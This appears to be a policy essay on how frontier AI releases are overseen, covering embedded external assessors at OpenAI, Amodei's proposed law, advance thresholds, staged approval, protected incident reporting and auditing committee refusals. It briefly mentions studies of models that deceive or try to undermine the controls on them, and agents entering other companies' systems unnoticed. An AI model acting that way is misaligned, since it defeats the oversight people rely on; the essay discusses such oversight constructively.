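Redactions can remove most of the reasoning from a published assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, was published without most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the missing information could have helped other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material, but readers had to trust its judgement of that material.

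OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors for a more limited pilot, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo may also tell the public about the limits on its work.

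In September, Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access. OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise.

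*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but if a finding concerns a planned release, the public may learn of it only after the model is out. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after it announced the pilot, so the four-month study could not affect the decision to release it.

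None of these evaluators can stop a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give a supervisor power to block large training runs, releases of highly capable models, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. All the laboratories would pay into a common fund, so that no laboratory paid its supervisor directly. The proposal is based on bank supervision, in which officials can move from a question to a warning and then to an order. Such supervision can still fail if officials are reluctant to use their strongest powers. Switzerland's regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

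Giving evaluators the power to stop a system would also make them easier to blame for its release than if they could only publish warnings. A supervisor with that power would be in much the same position as the agency official, with little of the benefit and a large share of the blame, and might block too much. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest partial remedies, including emergency stops that end unless an independent body extends them, a quick appeal, and a review of the supervisor's decisions not to act.

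### Amodei's proposals for a law

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI may improve AI, and pacing the development of the most capable models.

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the testing principle would have government agencies, or private testers they license, examine frontier models, and would let the government block a release or even a training run. Amodei also wants evaluators inside companies to work like bank supervisors, and he wants a qualified agency to block models that pass set levels of ability without matching safeguards. In June, Anthropic, in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had asked for published risk reports and at least one independent evaluator.

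Amodei wants the government to follow a defined procedure when it blocks a model. Anthropic had good reason to want one after the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two models in June under an unpublished order. Such a procedure would also make officials answerable for their reasons, including those for refusing.

Dario Amodei would also leave the courts a role. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his view that companies should be liable for harm when they fail to take "reasonable care", even if they obey AI regulations. This standard is closer to process accountability than the strict product liability that families are seeking against OpenAI is, so it would suit careful developers better.

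Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had asked in September whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. A law enforced by a public agency would partly answer that objection. But Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the new proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also called for shared limits that day, but Parekh notes that they named no one to enforce them.

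### Limits and deadlines set in advance

Approvers can become too strict after a scandal and too lax after a quiet period. Setting the standard in advance makes it harder for them to change it once they have seen a result. Medical research provides some evidence that this works. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large, publicly funded American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, after researchers had begun to register in advance which result would count as success. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the difference.

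AI companies seldom set firm limits. Of the twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues assessed, eight scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds, and many relied on vague phrases such as "meaningful uplift". Anthropic and OpenAI also allowed themselves to relax some safeguards if a competitor had gone ahead without those safeguards. A precise limit can also be wrong, as when the FDA applies the same statistical standard to diseases of very different severity.

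A decision deadline prevents a frightened committee from refusing by never answering. But deadlines for drug reviews led officials to rush approvals in the final weeks, and those drugs later had more safety problems. Rosenbacke and colleagues would instead have laboratories publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Each laboratory would also state in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next step. The laboratory would set no deadline for the checkers, which protects them from being rushed but does not prevent needless delay. A compromise would require an answer by a set date but let the committee postpone once if it names the test it needs. This is untested for AI, and a committee could still ask for a test it didn't need.

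### Staged approval and expiry dates

An approver who can reverse a decision has less reason to refuse. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 worked this way. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs on early signs of benefit, on condition that companies confirm the benefit in later trials. But a temporary approval can easily become permanent if nobody insists on the missing evidence. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 such approvals still had unfinished trials, 35 of which had passed their planned completion date.

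A small first stage also misses rare harms. If a system seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 90% chance of finding no serious harm. Even with a staged release, developers cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

Expiry dates are a way to deal with restrictions that outlast their purpose. If a ban ends after a year unless officials renew it, they have to justify it again to keep it. Congress set the law behind the FDA's review deadlines to expire after five years, and has used renewals to change the deadlines and add safety powers. This is evidence that expiry dates make legislators reconsider a law, but not that the legislators then decide correctly.

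Officials could renew a restriction out of habit, as easily as the American budget office's deadline for risky federal AI systems was extended. They could also let it lapse while the danger remained, because the company that wanted it removed would lobby harder than the people it protected. California's ban on Waymo's freeway rides avoids these problems by depending on a repair instead of a date, but nothing forces officials to decide promptly whether the repair is good enough.

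### Protected reporting, as in aviation

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake and survived. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names from reports and has no power to punish pilots. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will normally waive a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

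Denmark provides a clearer test of whether protection increases reporting. After a 2001 law protected people who reported aviation incidents, reports from Danish air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The danger of flying did not rise in proportion. A rise in reports from an AI company may likewise be a good sign, and voluntary reports can't show how often a fault occurs.

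The Cruise case exposed an incentive to hide mistakes, and protecting those who report them addresses it. If a company loses nothing by reporting honestly, even a small penalty for concealment makes reporting worthwhile. Some developers already offer part of this protection. The Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed let staff report breaches anonymously and promised to protect them from retaliation. But those reports stay inside the company unless it chooses to share them, as the 1974 warning stayed inside one airline.

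A shared reporting system for AI would have to settle whether reports can be used as evidence in court. States suing OpenAI rely partly on the company's own admissions about its agents. If reports could not be used as evidence, companies would disclose more near misses, but victims might lose proof they needed. Aviation excludes accidents from this protection, which is a reasonable compromise because it encourages people to report a fault before it hurts anyone. The exclusion works less well when nobody knows whether an incident did harm, as when an agent enters another company's systems unnoticed.

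### Auditing refusals: a committee that decided 100 cases

Suppose a committee considers 100 AI systems, approves 60 and refuses 40, and critics call this refusal rate excessive. As in the earlier examples, each system brings a benefit of 1 if all goes well and does a harm of 99 if it does not, so the right risk threshold is 1%. The table compares two possibilities. In both, the approved systems have a 0.2% risk.

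| | The refused systems were dangerous | The refused systems were safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of each refused system | 5% | 0.2% |
| Refusal rate | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that no approved system does serious harm | 89% | 89% |
| Average effect of the 40 refusals | Avoids a net loss of 160 | Gives up a net benefit of 32 |
| Chance of no serious harm if others use all 40 unchanged | 13% | 92% |

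The refusal rate and the likely record of the approved systems, which most reviews examine, would be the same whether all 40 refusals were right or all 40 were wrong. A committee that refused only 5% could be too cautious if those five systems were safe, and one that refused 80% could still have approved systems it should have refused. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar point about counting stops, since many stops may come from alert supervisors or from poor work earlier on. They give more weight to how many decisions changed after a challenge.

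The last row of the table shows how evidence from other organisations would help. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the committee was too cautious or that its refusals were right. If other organisations used all 40 refused systems and none did serious harm, that person should be about 88% sure that the committee was too cautious. If two of the systems did serious harm, they should be about 99% sure that the refusals were right. Auditors would also need to know how much good the systems did, because little is lost by refusing a harmless system that helps nobody.

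Other organisations would probably use only some of the refused systems, perhaps the safest ones, and might add safeguards that the committee had never seen. If they used ten and none did serious harm, the 88% would drop to about 62%, even if the ten were typical. Where the possible harm is small and reversible, the committee could get fairer evidence by choosing a few refused systems at random for a supervised trial, but it could not responsibly do this with a model that might help someone build a weapon.

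For the most dangerous systems, auditors would have to rely on the committee's records. They could give a second panel a random mix of approved and refused cases, without the original decisions or the outcomes, and compare its answers with the committee's. If the panel approved many of the refused systems, the committee would have to explain why it had refused them. But a panel that also feared press criticism might repeat the committee's mistakes, so its members should not have to answer publicly for individual cases.

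Auditors could also check a refusal against the committee's written risk estimates. If the committee estimated a system's risk at 0.3%, below its limit of 1%, and refused anyway, the stated danger can't explain the refusal. Members who expect an audit might learn to write 2% instead. Auditors could catch this over time by comparing the estimates with how often similar systems caused harm elsewhere, though only for harms common enough to measure.

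Even a complete audit of the 100 cases would leave out systems that nobody submitted. If developers learn that the committee refuses anything unusual, they may stop applying, and its refusal rate will fall even as it becomes stricter. Auditors would need to ask developers which projects they had abandoned and why. They would also need to check the answers against documents from the time, because a developer whose product failed for other reasons may blame the committee.
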